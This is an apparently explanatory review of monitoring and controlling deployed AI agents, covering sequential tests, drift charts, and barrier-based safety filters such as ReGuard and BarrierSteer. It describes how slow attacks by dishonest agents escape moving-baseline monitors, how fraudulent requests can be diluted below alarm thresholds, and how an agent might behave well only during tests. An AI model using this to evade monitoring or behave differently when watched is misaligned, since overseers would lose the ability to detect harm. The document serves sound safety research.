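*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a verifier assigns 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the rest a 50% chance, and both figures are accurate. The first group is so large that it contains about half of all successful runs, so a team that stops every run scored below 1% will stop about half of the runs that would have succeeded.

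E-valuator compares the whole sequence of scores so far with the sequences from past runs. Its measure of evidence is the density ratio

M_t = p₀(S₁, …, S_t) / p₁(S₁, …, S_t),

where p₀ describes the scores of failed runs and p₁ those of successful ones. This is a likelihood ratio, and if the team knew both distributions exactly, it would be an e-process. No other e-process would grow faster on average, in logarithms, during a failed run.

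Since the distributions are unknown, E-valuator estimates the ratio by training a simple classifier for each step. Suppose 60% of runs succeed overall, and the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance of success. The odds of failure were 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 before the run started and are now 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the ratio is 4 ÷ (2/3) = 6.

An error in this estimate would invalidate the usual alarm level of 20, so E-valuator sets the level from a separate group of successful runs. It records the highest ratio each run reaches at any step and chooses a level that nearly all of these peaks stay below. Suppose the team wants 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 5%. If E-valuator sets the level at the highest of n peaks, the level will be too low only if all n peaks fall in the lowest 95% of possible peaks, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. This probability drops below 5% at n = 59. With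 fewer successful runs, even the highest peak can't give the required confidence, so E-valuator never raises an alarm.

In practice, the team needs more than 59 runs, because failed runs don't count towards the 59 and half of the calibration runs in the experiments went into learning the ratio. The 5% chance that the level is too low also adds to the 5% false alarm rate, so the combined rate could be as high as 10%. To keep the combined rate within 5%, Sadhuka and colleagues allow 4.5% for false alarms and 0.5% for the chance that the level is too low, which requires 116 successful runs for the level alone.

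The tests of E-valuator covered three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8k, MATH and AIME) and three sets of general or medical questions (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). The agents were Claude Sonnet 4 and two tool-using agents, Aviary and OctoTools. E-valuator kept the false alarm rate below the chosen limit on all six datasets. The following results are for HotpotQA with a limit of 40%.

| Rule for stopping a run | Successful runs stopped | Failed runs stopped |
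|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score falls below the limit | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a level from Ville's inequality, relaxed at the last step | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's score with a calibrated level | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The second row shows the effect of treating an estimated ratio as exact, and the third shows that calibration alone isn't enough to catch most failures. But a team using E-valuator at this setting would also abandon nearly a third of the runs that would have succeeded.

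On MATH, stopping runs early with E-valuator cut token use by 16% but lowered the agent's accuracy from 57% to 49%. That is only slightly better than skipping 16% of the problems at random, which would have left accuracy at about 48%. Rules based on the verifier's score alone did worse, needing more than 98% of the tokens to reach comparable accuracy. At best, E-valuator kept 90% of an agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

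### What the guarantees leave out

A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies every limit on false alarms described here, so these limits don't guarantee that a monitor will detect failures. Timans and colleagues prove bounds on the detection time under some conditions. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that a team could swap the two hypotheses to limit missed failures instead, but the team would then lose the limit on false alarms. Limiting both kinds of error requires a score that separates good cases from bad ones well enough.

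The verifiers in the E-valuator experiments only weakly distinguished successful runs from failed ones, with AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing. If successful and failed runs produce the same scores, no way of combining those scores can tell the runs apart.

The calibration data must also resemble the runs that the team is monitoring. If the AI company updates the shop's model and the new version takes more steps to reach correct answers, its successful runs may produce lower scores before they finish. E-valuator could then stop far more than 5% of them. To recalibrate, the team would need at least 59 more verified successful runs from a version it had only just started using.

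An attacker can exploit the way the stake shrinks after each success. With the bet on a 3% failure rate, about 54 successes cancel out one failure, so a group of customers who send 54 ordinary requests for each fraudulent one can keep the stake roughly level while the agent fails in 1.8% of their cases. Adding a bet on a lower failure rate would eventually expose them. But if they send enough ordinary requests to bring fraud down to 1% of the total, the agent is within its limit and no alarm is due, even though the shop pays ten fraudulent refunds a day at 1,000 requests a day.

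## Can a monitor accept harmless change and still catch harmful change?

Within a year, the shop will probably sell new products, revise its refund policy and receive a new version of the model behind its agent. If a monitor raised an alarm for each of these changes, the team would soon stop reading the alarms. But some of the changes will cause the agent to make more mistakes, and the team needs to know which ones.

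### Kinds of shift

The agent's average loss depends on which cases arrive, what outcome belongs to each case, and what the agent does. For a case x, an outcome y and an agent that answers f(x), the expected loss is

R = Σ P(x) P(y|x) ℓ(f(x), y),

where the sum runs over all cases and outcomes, and ℓ is the loss, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A change in P(x), in P(y|x) or in f can raise R, lower it or leave it the same.

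| What changes | Harmless example | Harmful example |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs, P(x) | Customers ask more about kettles, which the agent handles as well as anything else | Customers ask more about gifts, which it often gets wrong |
| The relation of input to outcome, P(y\|x) | The carrier becomes more punctual, so more of the agent's delivery dates come true | The shop shortens its refund period and the agent still applies the old one |
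| The system, f | An update makes the agent's replies shorter | An update makes the agent approve refunds without checking the order |

If only the mix of cases changes, an agent that gets 5% of every kind of question wrong will still get 5% wrong overall. So knowing the kind of shift doesn't tell the team whether it is harmful. This is why Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor the loss and raise an alarm only when it rises by more than a chosen tolerance.

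Setting the tolerance means deciding how much harm to accept. At 1,000 answers a day, a tolerance of five percentage points allows up to 50 extra wrong answers a day indefinitely. The tolerance can also hide serious harm to a small group. If 5% of customers write in Polish and the agent's error rate on their questions rises from 5% to 60%, the overall rate rises only to 7.75%. A separate chart for Polish would show the problem, but it would include only about five of the 100 answers that the employee checks each day.

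A monitor with a lower tolerance is still slow to find small harms. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a detector whose expected delay is longer when the shift raises the loss less.

### Combining a few true labels with many guesses

Measuring harm requires labels, and a second model's verdicts are easy to obtain but may be wrong. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* describes a way to combine labels with these verdicts. Suppose a second model marks 12% of 1,000 answers as wrong. An employee and the second model both check another 100 answers, chosen at random. The employee finds seven errors and the second model marks 11. The second model overstates the error rate by four percentage points on these answers, so the corrected estimate is 12% − 4%, or 8%.

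If the employee's verdicts are correct, this estimate is right on average, however bad the second model is. If the second model starts flagging more correct answers, the employee's sample will include more of these errors and the correction will grow. A poor second model makes the estimate noisier, and the method then gives that model's verdicts less weight.

In one test, a small language model answered questions that got harder starting at step 200. At each step, the monitor received one answer with a true label and 15 without. The average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the true labels. The alarm came at about step 450 when the second model was GPT-4.1, and at about step 509 when it was a much smaller model. In a test on images, a monitor without any true labels never raised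 an alarm. The default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a stricter monitor would have taken longer.

### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

As in the earlier example of hospital readmissions, a useful warning can look like a wrong prediction once doctors have acted on it, and retraining a model on the resulting records can do harm. Suppose a model correctly estimates a 40% risk of sepsis for each of 100 patients, and doctors treat 80 of them, which lowers the risk for those 80 to 10%. Only about 16 of the 100 patients then develop sepsis. A model retrained on these records will estimate a risk of about 16% for similar patients, and doctors may stop treating them.

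*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) studies how to monitor a model when its predictions affect the outcomes they predict, an effect it calls performativity. Judging the model only on untreated patients can be misleading, because which patients go untreated depends on how much doctors trust the model.

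Suppose half of all patients have a 10% risk of sepsis and half have a 40% risk, and the model predicts "no sepsis" for anyone below 50%. If doctors treat 80% of the higher-risk patients and none of the others, the model is wrong about 15% of untreated patients. If doctors lose confidence and treat only 20% of the higher-risk patients, it is wrong about 23%. A chart of the overall error rate could raise an alarm even though neither the model nor the patients had changed.

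Feng and colleagues instead compare patients who received the same prediction. Among untreated patients with a prediction of 40%, about 40% should develop sepsis, however many others the doctors treated. This works under either of two conditions:

- Among patients with the same prediction, the doctors' choice of treatment reveals nothing more about a patient's risk. If doctors also consider age, the chart can compare patients with the same prediction and age.
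- The doctors do use information that nobody records, but the resulting bias stays constant. If they pick out the sickest patients, perhaps only 30% of the untreated patients with a 40% prediction develop sepsis. A later rise from 30% to 40% would still reveal a change of ten percentage points.

Their chart is a form of CUSUM. In its simplest version, each untreated patient contributes their outcome (1 or 0) minus the risk expected from earlier patients with the same prediction. At an expected risk of 40%, a patient who develops sepsis adds 0.6 and one who doesn't subtracts 0.4. The chart finds the recent stretch of patients whose total is furthest from zero in either direction. It uses dynamic limits, as Franck and colleagues' chart does.

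In a simulation where only the doctors' behaviour changed, a chart of the overall error rate raised far more false alarms than intended, while the new chart kept to its 10% limit. The new chart exceeded that limit when it had too few early patients to learn the normal risks.

Doctors' trust in the model slowed detection when the model went wrong mainly for high-risk patients, because doctors left few of those patients untreated. In the highest-trust setting, a chart that weighted patients by their chance of treatment had no statistical power, even when given the true chances. When the model also went wrong for low-risk patients, trust made little difference.

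Power fell by 30% in the worst case where the second condition failed. In that simulation, doctors began relying more on unrecorded information at the moment the model deteriorated. Feng and colleagues consider this unlikely because doctors would have to know exactly when the model had failed. But doctors who noticed the failure a few weeks later might react similarly. In the simulations, power fell less the later doctors reacted.

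The researchers also monitored a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using records from 2,434 patients. The chart raised an alarm for the unchanged model in late 2020. Possible causes included new practices for giving anti-nausea drugs and a different mix of patients during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the chart didn't distinguish between them. A version they kept retraining caused no alarm, and its AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.59. The chart can therefore accept a model that keeps changing, as long as its predicted risks stay accurate. The comparison isn't quite fair to the unchanged model, though, because the researchers began monitoring the retrained one about ten months later.

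### Fixed and moving baselines

If the team can't measure harm directly, it may have to monitor behaviour instead, such as the wording of replies or the share of refunds approved. It then needs a baseline, a period of behaviour that it treats as normal. This can be a fixed baseline, such as the agent's first month, or a moving baseline, such as the last four weeks, which follows the agent as it changes.

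The same property lets a moving baseline follow a slow decline. Suppose the agent's error rate starts at 5% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a week. For a drift of v a day and a window of w days, the difference between today's expected value and the average of the window is

v(w + 1)/2.

With a window of 28 days, this is about 0.2 percentage points, less than a tenth of the standard deviation of the daily figure when the employee checks 100 answers. The chart will almost never detect a difference this small. After a year the error rate has reached 10.2%, and a fixed baseline would show a rise of more than five points.

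In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) compared the two kinds of baseline on five simulated agents that learned from one another. The agents used GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, and each had a memory of questions and answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and ten had answers that changed, such as a question about the weather. For each changing question, one agent received updates, and the others could learn a new answer only by asking other agents.

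Some agents stored an answer only if they didn't already have one. Their accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, no better than chance. Agents that kept storing new answers and favoured recent ones did much better. Their behaviour kept changing, and a useful monitor would have to accept that change.

The researchers reduced all the agents' answers at each step to a single number that reflected how the group's behaviour differed from its behaviour at other steps, then applied Shewhart's limits to that number. With a fixed baseline from steps 100 to 300, the number drifted below the lower limit and the chart raised repeated false alarms. With a moving baseline of the previous 200 steps, the number stayed mostly within the limits. The researchers calculated the number from the whole run, so both charts used information from later steps that a live monitor would not have.

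The researchers then added a dishonest agent that, partway through, began answering other agents with a planted phrase. The moving chart raised several alarms when the change was abrupt. It raised few when the change was gradual, and the honest agents' accuracy settled lower than after the abrupt change. Slower attacks again caused fewer alarms in 100 repetitions that used a simple rule in place of the language model.

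Larger simulations gave mixed results. In one system of 100,000 simple agents, 100 dishonest ones spread the phrase to 57% of the others without raising the alarm rate. With fewer questions in circulation, a single dishonest agent could spread it to all the others. But in such runs with 1,000 agents or more, the chart raised alarms 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as in matched runs without an attack.

### What the researchers proved

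Helm and colleagues first prove that a moving baseline absorbs a sudden, lasting shift. Once the baseline's window contains only observations from after the shift, its average has moved as far as they have, and the probability of an alarm returns to the ordinary false alarm rate. A CUSUM chart with a moving baseline has the same weakness, because the absorption comes from the baseline, not from how the chart adds up evidence.

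Their main theorem shows that if there are enough dishonest agents and the change is slow enough, the agents can shift the system by any amount below some ceiling while keeping the probability of an alarm at each step arbitrarily close to the false alarm rate. This limits what the moving chart can detect at each step, but not the evidence that a monitor with a fixed baseline could add up over the whole period.

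The theorem assumes that observations during normal operation are independent and come from one unchanging distribution with few extreme values. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't true of their own simulation, though they expect the result to extend to some kinds of dependent data. Three further regularity conditions require, roughly, that:

- up to some limit, the shift is proportional to the expected number of dishonest answers
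- the size of the shift becomes more predictable as the number of dishonest agents grows
- rarer dishonest answers have a smaller effect on the monitored number at each step.

The researchers assume these conditions and don't derive them from how real agents behave.

According to a second theorem, the moving chart accepts honest learning but misses slow attacks, while the fixed chart catches attacks but raises false alarms about honest learning. The proof covers the missed attacks and the false alarms, but it doesn't separately prove that the fixed chart catches attacks. An attack that stayed well within the fixed chart's limits could escape it too.

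Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor at all can both accept honest change and catch every adversary. They haven't proved this.

### A limit on every detector

A simpler limit does apply to every detector. Let P be the distribution of one observation when nothing is wrong, and Q its distribution under the harmful behaviour. A detector raises an alarm for some records of n observations and stays silent for the rest. Its false alarm rate is the probability under P that the record raises an alarm, and its power is the same probability under Q.

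The difference between these two probabilities can't exceed the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any group of records. Pinsker's inequality states that this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, measured in nats. For independent observations, the KL divergences add up. Therefore

power − false alarm rate ≤ √(n × KL / 2).

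For a rise in the agent's error rate from 5% to 7%, the KL divergence is about 0.0038. After 100 checked answers, the bound is 0.43, so a detector with a 5% false alarm rate has at most 48% power, however it analyses those answers. Real detectors may do much worse. Above about 530 answers, the bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. If the observations depend on one another, the KL divergence of the whole record replaces n × KL.

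An adversary can reduce the KL divergence by departing less from normal behaviour, down to zero for exact imitation. For a small increase d in an error rate of p, the KL divergence is approximately d²/[2p(1 − p)], so the bound becomes

d√n / [2√(p(1 − p))].

Halving the departure quadruples the number of observations a detector needs for the same ceiling. If an adversary keeps this ceiling fixed, the number of extra errors it can cause over n cases grows only with √n. With a normal error rate of 5% and a ceiling of 0.1, it can cause about four extra errors in 10,000 cases and 44 in a million.

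With a fixed baseline, an adversary therefore has to lower its harmful rate as the record grows. If the rate stays constant, the bound eventually stops protecting the adversary. A moving baseline discards the old record, which removes much of this constraint. But the limit applies to the number of errors and not their severity, so four extra wrong delivery dates, which hardly matter, count the same as four leaked customer databases, which could close the shop.

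Accepting harmless change also makes detection harder. A detector must keep false alarms rare under every behaviour that the team accepts, so the relevant KL divergence is that of the harmful behaviour from the closest acceptable one. Suppose the harmful error rate is 8%. If the team accepts only a 5% rate, the KL divergence is 0.0081. If the team accepts any rate up to 7%, the divergence falls to 0.00074, and the detector needs 11 times as many cases to have the same upper bound on its power.

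This doesn't settle Helm and colleagues' conjecture, because it leaves open how closely an attack must resemble honest learning. Other evidence can sometimes distinguish the two. For example, 40 questions in their simulation had permanent answers, and honest learning gives an agent no reason to start getting those wrong.

### Remedies and their costs

The shop could use the same idea by keeping 200 old delivery questions with known answers and testing the agent on them every week, while also tracking its daily behaviour on a moving chart. New products wouldn't affect the weekly test. If the agent's error rate on these questions rose from 5% to 10%, even over a year, it would get about 20 wrong instead of ten.

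A fixed test must be updated because a change in policy can make the old answers wrong. It also misses failures on new kinds of question, and an agent that recognises the test could behave well only during the test. Helm and colleagues add that an adversary already active during the reference period can influence what the monitor treats as normal.

Running several monitors together may leave an adversary fewer ways to escape detection. Helm and colleagues suggest combining a moving Shewhart chart with a moving CUSUM chart, since one may catch a change that the other misses, but they haven't tested the combination. Each extra monitor also adds false alarms unless the team raises the alarm threshold on all of them, which delays detection. Combining charts also doesn't remove the weakness of a moving baseline if they all use the same one.

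The team could instead keep the baseline fixed until a person approves a new one, but a series of small, acceptable losses could then add up to a large one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this problem, which drug researchers call bio-creep. Successive proposed updates to a medical classifier alternated between slightly worsening its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and slightly worsening its specificity, and each update improved the other measure by half as much.

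| Approval policy | Final specificity | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.7% | 78.8% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.9% | 71.5% |
| Compare with every approved version | 78.1% | 77.8% |

Comparing updates only with the first version also worked here, but it failed when that version was weak. In another simulation, the first version had a specificity of 69.7%, and the updates improved at first, then alternately declined and recovered. A policy that compared them only with the first version approved about 42 updates and ended at a specificity of 74.9%, while one that compared them with every approved version ended at 79.9%. A fixed baseline can be too lenient once the system has improved.

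Stricter approval delays good updates. In a simulation where every proposed update was a large improvement, specificity averaged 79.0% under a policy that approved everything, 77.0% under one that compared each update with the last approved version, and 75.3% under one that compared it with every approved version. The strictest policy also failed when the versions' relative merits kept changing. Its final specificity was 63.2%, while keeping the first version would have given 77.2%.

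Feng and colleagues conclude that automatic rules can't control errors indefinitely without holding back many good updates. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years and let automatic rules handle the updates in between.

At the shop, whoever approves the new baseline each month should compare the agent's results with the first baseline as well as the previous month's. A rise of 0.1 percentage points a week would be easy to miss against the previous month's baseline, but clear against the first by the end of the year.

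## Can feedback control keep a model's behaviour within safe limits?

Most of the monitors described so far raise an alarm after the agent's behaviour has changed, and by then some customers will have received wrong answers. Control engineers try to act earlier by predicting where each action would lead and replacing any that would make a failure unavoidable.

### Safe sets and safety filters

Suppose the shop's agent pays refunds from an account that it must never overdraw. The account holds $500, no more money is coming in, and the agent has already promised $300 in refunds, which the bank will pay out tomorrow. The state consists of the balance and the promised refunds. An action is approving or refusing the next refund, and the dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and the action. The failure set contains every state that must never occur, here those with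 a negative balance.

The safe set contains the states from which some course of action avoids failure indefinitely. A state can be outside this set before any failure has occurred. If the agent had promised $800 instead of $300, the account would still hold $500 today, but it would be overdrawn tomorrow whatever the agent did next.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply this idea to language-model agents. They use a safety value function,

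V = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ),

where a policy is a way of choosing actions and ℓ is the failure margin, the distance from the failure set. V is therefore the smallest margin the system will ever have if it does its best from now on. With $300 promised, the agent's best course is to approve nothing more, which leaves at least $200 in the account, so V = 200. With $800 promised, V = −300. The safe set consists of the states where V is zero or more.

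A safety filter that uses this function to supervise an agent has three parts. The monitor calculates the value that would remain after a proposed action. The fallback policy supplies a safer action. The switching rule allows the proposed action if the remaining value is positive and otherwise uses the fallback. With $300 already promised, a new refund of $150 would leave $50, so the filter would allow it. A refund of $250 would leave −$50, so the fallback would refuse it or pass it to a person. A check of today's balance alone would have allowed the $250 refund.

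Calculating V exactly means considering every possible future, which is impossible for most tasks that involve language. Pandya and colleagues approximate V by trial and error in a simulator. The value of an action is the smaller of the margin just after the action and the best value still available from there. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to estimate this value from a written description of the situation. The filter can only be as good as that description, which raises the question of observability, meaning whether a system's outputs reveal its internal state.

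### A barrier function in numbers

A barrier function replaces the search through possible futures with a condition that the filter checks at each step. If h is the margin, the filter allows an action only when

h(next) ≥ γ × h(now),

where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.8, the margin may shrink by at most 20% a step.

Suppose the account has $1,000 that the agent hasn't promised to anyone. The agent may promise $200 at the first step, $160 at the second and $128 at the third. It can continue like this forever without the margin reaching zero. Now suppose disputed card payments take another $100 out of the account at every step, and the filter's model of the dynamics omits them. If the agent always promises as much as the filter allows, the margin changes as follows.

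| Step | Margin if predictions are right | Margin if each prediction is $100 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $800 | $700 |
| 2 | $640 | $460 |
| 3 | $512 | $268 |
| 4 | $410 | $114 |
| 5 | $328 | −$8 |

The filter approved every one of these steps, yet the margin is negative by the fifth.

If the team knows that predictions can be $100 too high, it can require a predicted margin of at least 0.8h + $100. Once the margin falls below $500, however, even an agent that promises nothing fails this test, and only new money would let it pass. If no money comes in, the account was never in its safe set, because the disputes would eventually empty it whatever the agent did. A margin therefore qualifies as a control barrier function only if there is always an available action that satisfies the condition, and someone has to prove this for each system.

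### Recovery compared with refusal

Pandya and colleagues tested their filter, ReGuard, in three simulations. In the first, a language model steered a car past obstacles by choosing left, right or straight on at each step. The failure margin was the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For comparison, the researchers trained a filter that received the car's exact position and heading instead of a description.

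| System choosing the actions | Reached the goal safely | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another language model's safety verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |

The three general-purpose models scored low partly because, unlike ReGuard, they had not been trained in this simulator. The third row is more informative. When the researchers replaced the language model's verdicts with labels from the filter that knew the exact positions, the same kind of training reached 81.9%, so poor information about which actions were safe had held the weaker version back.

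ReGuard's monitor rarely intervened unnecessarily. It rejected only 1% of the actions from which the best possible driving could still have recovered. But it overestimated its own fallback, recognising only 56% of the actions from which the fallback could not recover.

Many guardrails for language models only classify an output and block it if it looks unsafe. Pandya and colleagues retrained one of these, LlamaGuard, on driving data and compared it with ReGuard on three language models of different sizes. ReGuard produced the most safe arrivals with all three. LlamaGuard had the lowest crash rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it blocked an action, whereas a real car would still be on the road. With LlamaGuard, the cars reached their goal no more often than they did without a guardrail.

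Adding a fallback policy to LlamaGuard made little difference, even when that policy drove well on its own. LlamaGuard had learned to recognise actions that cause a crash at the next step, and by then it was often too late to steer away. ReGuard learned its monitor and its fallback together, so it intervened while the fallback still had time to steer away.

In the second simulation, an agent had to bring a shopping basket under $50 before checkout and could remove at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight baskets, while three Llama models without safety training succeeded with four or five. Eight baskets are too few to rank the systems. Llama-3.1-8B failed on one basket because it removed cheap items and reached the five-item limit with the expensive ones still in the basket.

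In the third test, ReGuard could only advise a driver, played by another language model. When it gave advice only at moments its monitor classed as dangerous, safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver who acted only on advice that seemed urgent, they rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard gave advice at 62% of steps with the first driver and 72% with the second, and a human driver might soon have started ignoring it. The researchers also told ReGuard which manoeuvre to recommend, so the test measured how well it persuaded the driver, not how well it chose manoeuvres.

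ReGuard needs a simulator that gives the true outcome of each action, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many agent tasks don't have one. At the shop, the simulator would have to predict what customers do after a refusal. The filter also learns one fixed definition of failure, so a filter trained to prevent overdrafts would not detect unlawful refusals.

### Filtering text as the model writes it

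Barrier methods can also control what a model writes. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) notes that retraining a model to behave better is expensive. A barrier instead acts while the model is in use. In *CBF-LLM*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2024) treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Each chosen token is added to the end of the text, so the dynamics are known exactly and any error must come from how the safety margin is measured.

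The margin comes from a classifier that scores text as positive, neutral or negative. It is the positive score minus the larger of the other two. Suppose the current text has a margin of 0.5 and γ is 0.8. A token that would lower the margin to 0.45 stays available. The filter removes a token that would lower it to 0.3 by setting its probability to zero, even though the text would still count as positive. If the removed tokens had a combined probability of 30%, the filter divides the remaining probabilities by 0.7 so that they add up to 1 again.

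Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) prove in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* that this correction gives the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the model's own, out of all those that obey the rule. In this example the divergence is ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats. They applied the filter to Llama 3 to produce positive text, and report that it reduced the number of interventions needed.

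The guarantee assumes that the text starts with a positive margin. A neutral opening has a negative margin, because its neutral score is the highest of the three. If the margin starts at −0.5, the rule requires it to be at least −0.4 after one token and at least −0.32 after two. The deficit must shrink by at least a fifth with each token, but the rule alone never forces it to reach zero.

The classifier was also trained on complete texts but has to judge fragments such as "It is a". A sentence that begins with a criticism and ends with a compliment may be blocked before it reaches the compliment. Miyaoka and Inoue therefore describe a version that generates several tokens at a time and applies the rule only to the result. This version can allow such sentences, but it doesn't limit the margin between checks.

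### Steering a model's internal activations

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, and revises them layer by layer. The last token's final activations determine which word comes next. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) proposes controlling this process before the model chooses a word. It treats the layers as time steps and adds one token at the start of the text. A controller can change that token's activations freely. The margin is a toxicity threshold minus a classifier's score for the last token.

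The controller affects the last token only indirectly, by changing the first token, which influences the last one through attention, the mechanism by which tokens affect each other. Similarly, a car's brake changes its speed at once and its position only later. Silvestre and colleagues prove that for almost every choice of attention weights, the first token has enough influence to keep the margin positive, as long as there is always some direction in which the classifier's score changes. They treat the layers as a continuous flow and do not design the controller.

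Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, built and tested a method that learns its boundary from examples. They collected activations from one layer while models gave safe and unsafe answers, and trained a small neural network b to be positive for the safe ones and negative for the unsafe ones. When b is negative for a new token, their method, BarrierSteer, makes the smallest correction for which

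∇b · u + αb ≥ 0.

Here u is the change in activations from one token to the next, ∇b points in the direction in which b rises fastest, and α is the steering strength. With b = −1 and the default α of 0.01, the change must raise b by at least 0.01, or 1% of the violation. At this minimum rate, a violation would take about 69 tokens to halve. In practice, the correction also cancels any movement deeper into the unsafe region. A formula gives the correction directly, so on the smallest model it took 2.4 milliseconds per steered token, compared with 191 milliseconds for an earlier method that searched for a correction in 100 steps.

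Tran and colleagues tested four open models on harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, using nine known attack methods. They also used an adaptive attack, which searches for weaknesses in the defended model. An automatic classifier labelled each answer as harmful or not. Each cell gives the result without and with BarrierSteer.

| Model | Nine known attacks succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | School mathematics correct |
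|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by at most 1.7 percentage points, for Ministral-8B. The paper describes the models' usefulness as preserved, but Qwen2-1.5B lost nearly half of its accuracy in mathematics. Weaker steering didn't help, since its mathematics accuracy was still 13.0% at a tenth of the default strength. Stronger steering cut the adaptive attack's success rate on this model to 1.3%, but the model then refused 70% of harmless prompts and its general-knowledge score fell from 56% to 44%.

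An overseer can also combine barriers for different kinds of harm. Tran and colleagues trained one for each of 14 risk categories. On Qwen2-1.5B, a single barrier reduced the share of harmful answers across all categories from 22.8% to 4.7% on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.9%.

A barrier condition allows the margin to come as close to zero as it likes, so a small error can push it over. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a buffer to the method of Silvestre and colleagues. They define a penalty that grows without limit as the margin h falls towards a minimum ε, for example

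ln[h/(h − ε)].

With ε = 0.1, the penalty rises from 0.4 at a margin of 0.3 to 2.4 at a margin of 0.11. The controller must keep reducing the penalty until the margin is back at a chosen level. Singh and colleagues prove that the margin then never falls below the lower of that level and its starting value.

Singh and colleagues illustrated this on a toy transformer with two tokens, each a point on a circle. With the ordinary barrier, the margin fell to 0.08 or less in half of 150 trials. With the buffer, the median smallest margin was 0.34. The margin still fell below the minimum of 0.1 in two of the 150 trials, probably because the proof assumes continuous correction while the simulation corrected in steps. The buffer also took about 56 times as much control effort, and they did not measure how corrections of that size would affect the quality of real text.

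### What the guarantee covers

All of these theorems concern a mathematical margin, and someone has to connect that margin to harm. For BarrierSteer, an automatic or human judge labelled whole answers, and every token in a harmful answer then counted as unsafe, including any harmless opening words. If the shop trained a barrier on rude replies, a polite refusal that broke consumer law would have a comfortable positive margin. Tran and colleagues state that their guarantee applies to activations, not to the output text, and depends on the learned boundary matching the intended one.

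The modelled dynamics also differ from those of a working language model. BarrierSteer assumes it can freely set the change from one token to the next, and relies on a straight-line approximation near the current activations. Silvestre and colleagues and Singh and colleagues replace a fixed number of layers with continuous time. Singh and colleagues also note that the result for "almost every choice of attention weights" holds for one state at a time, and that the weights that fail may differ from state to state. A developer would have to check a particular model across every state it might visit before relying on the result.

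Some kinds of error are manageable if someone can bound them. Suppose the controller uses a smooth stand-in for the real toxicity classifier, and their scores never differ by more than 0.04. Keeping a margin of at least 0.1 on the stand-in then ensures a margin of at least 0.06 on the real classifier. But a bound measured on familiar text may fail on unfamiliar text. Singh and colleagues also exclude any prompt that starts too close to the boundary or is approaching it too quickly, and they offer no method for handling these prompts, which a customer can send to the shop's agent.

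Attackers look for inputs where the margin is positive but the output is still harmful. BarrierSteer's near-zero attack success rates are for attack methods that Tran and colleagues also used to train the barriers, though the harmful requests were new. The adaptive attack, which wasn't used in training, still succeeded about half the time on Gemma-2-9B, with large differences between runs. In the toy transformer, Singh and colleagues let an adversary disturb the controller's corrections. At a disturbance of 0.1, the margin fell below zero in 55% of trials with the ordinary barrier and 18% with the buffered one. At 0.2, it fell below zero in 78% and 65% of trials, so the buffer helped much less against the larger disturbance.

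A filter also needs something safe to switch to. If V is negative, no policy can prevent the failure, even with better monitoring. A chatbot can usually stop writing, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer's records may leave them in neither place. When none of a model's possible next tokens satisfies the barrier, Miyaoka and Inoue's filter has no token to select. They suggest tolerating a small probability of breaking the rule, which gives up the strict guarantee. Singh and colleagues' algorithm reports that its certificate is unavailable when it can no longer influence the margin. Near that point, corrections may also have to be enormous, and the proof sets no limit on their size. An overseer can sometimes create a fallback in advance, for instance by holding every refund for a day so that someone can still cancel it.

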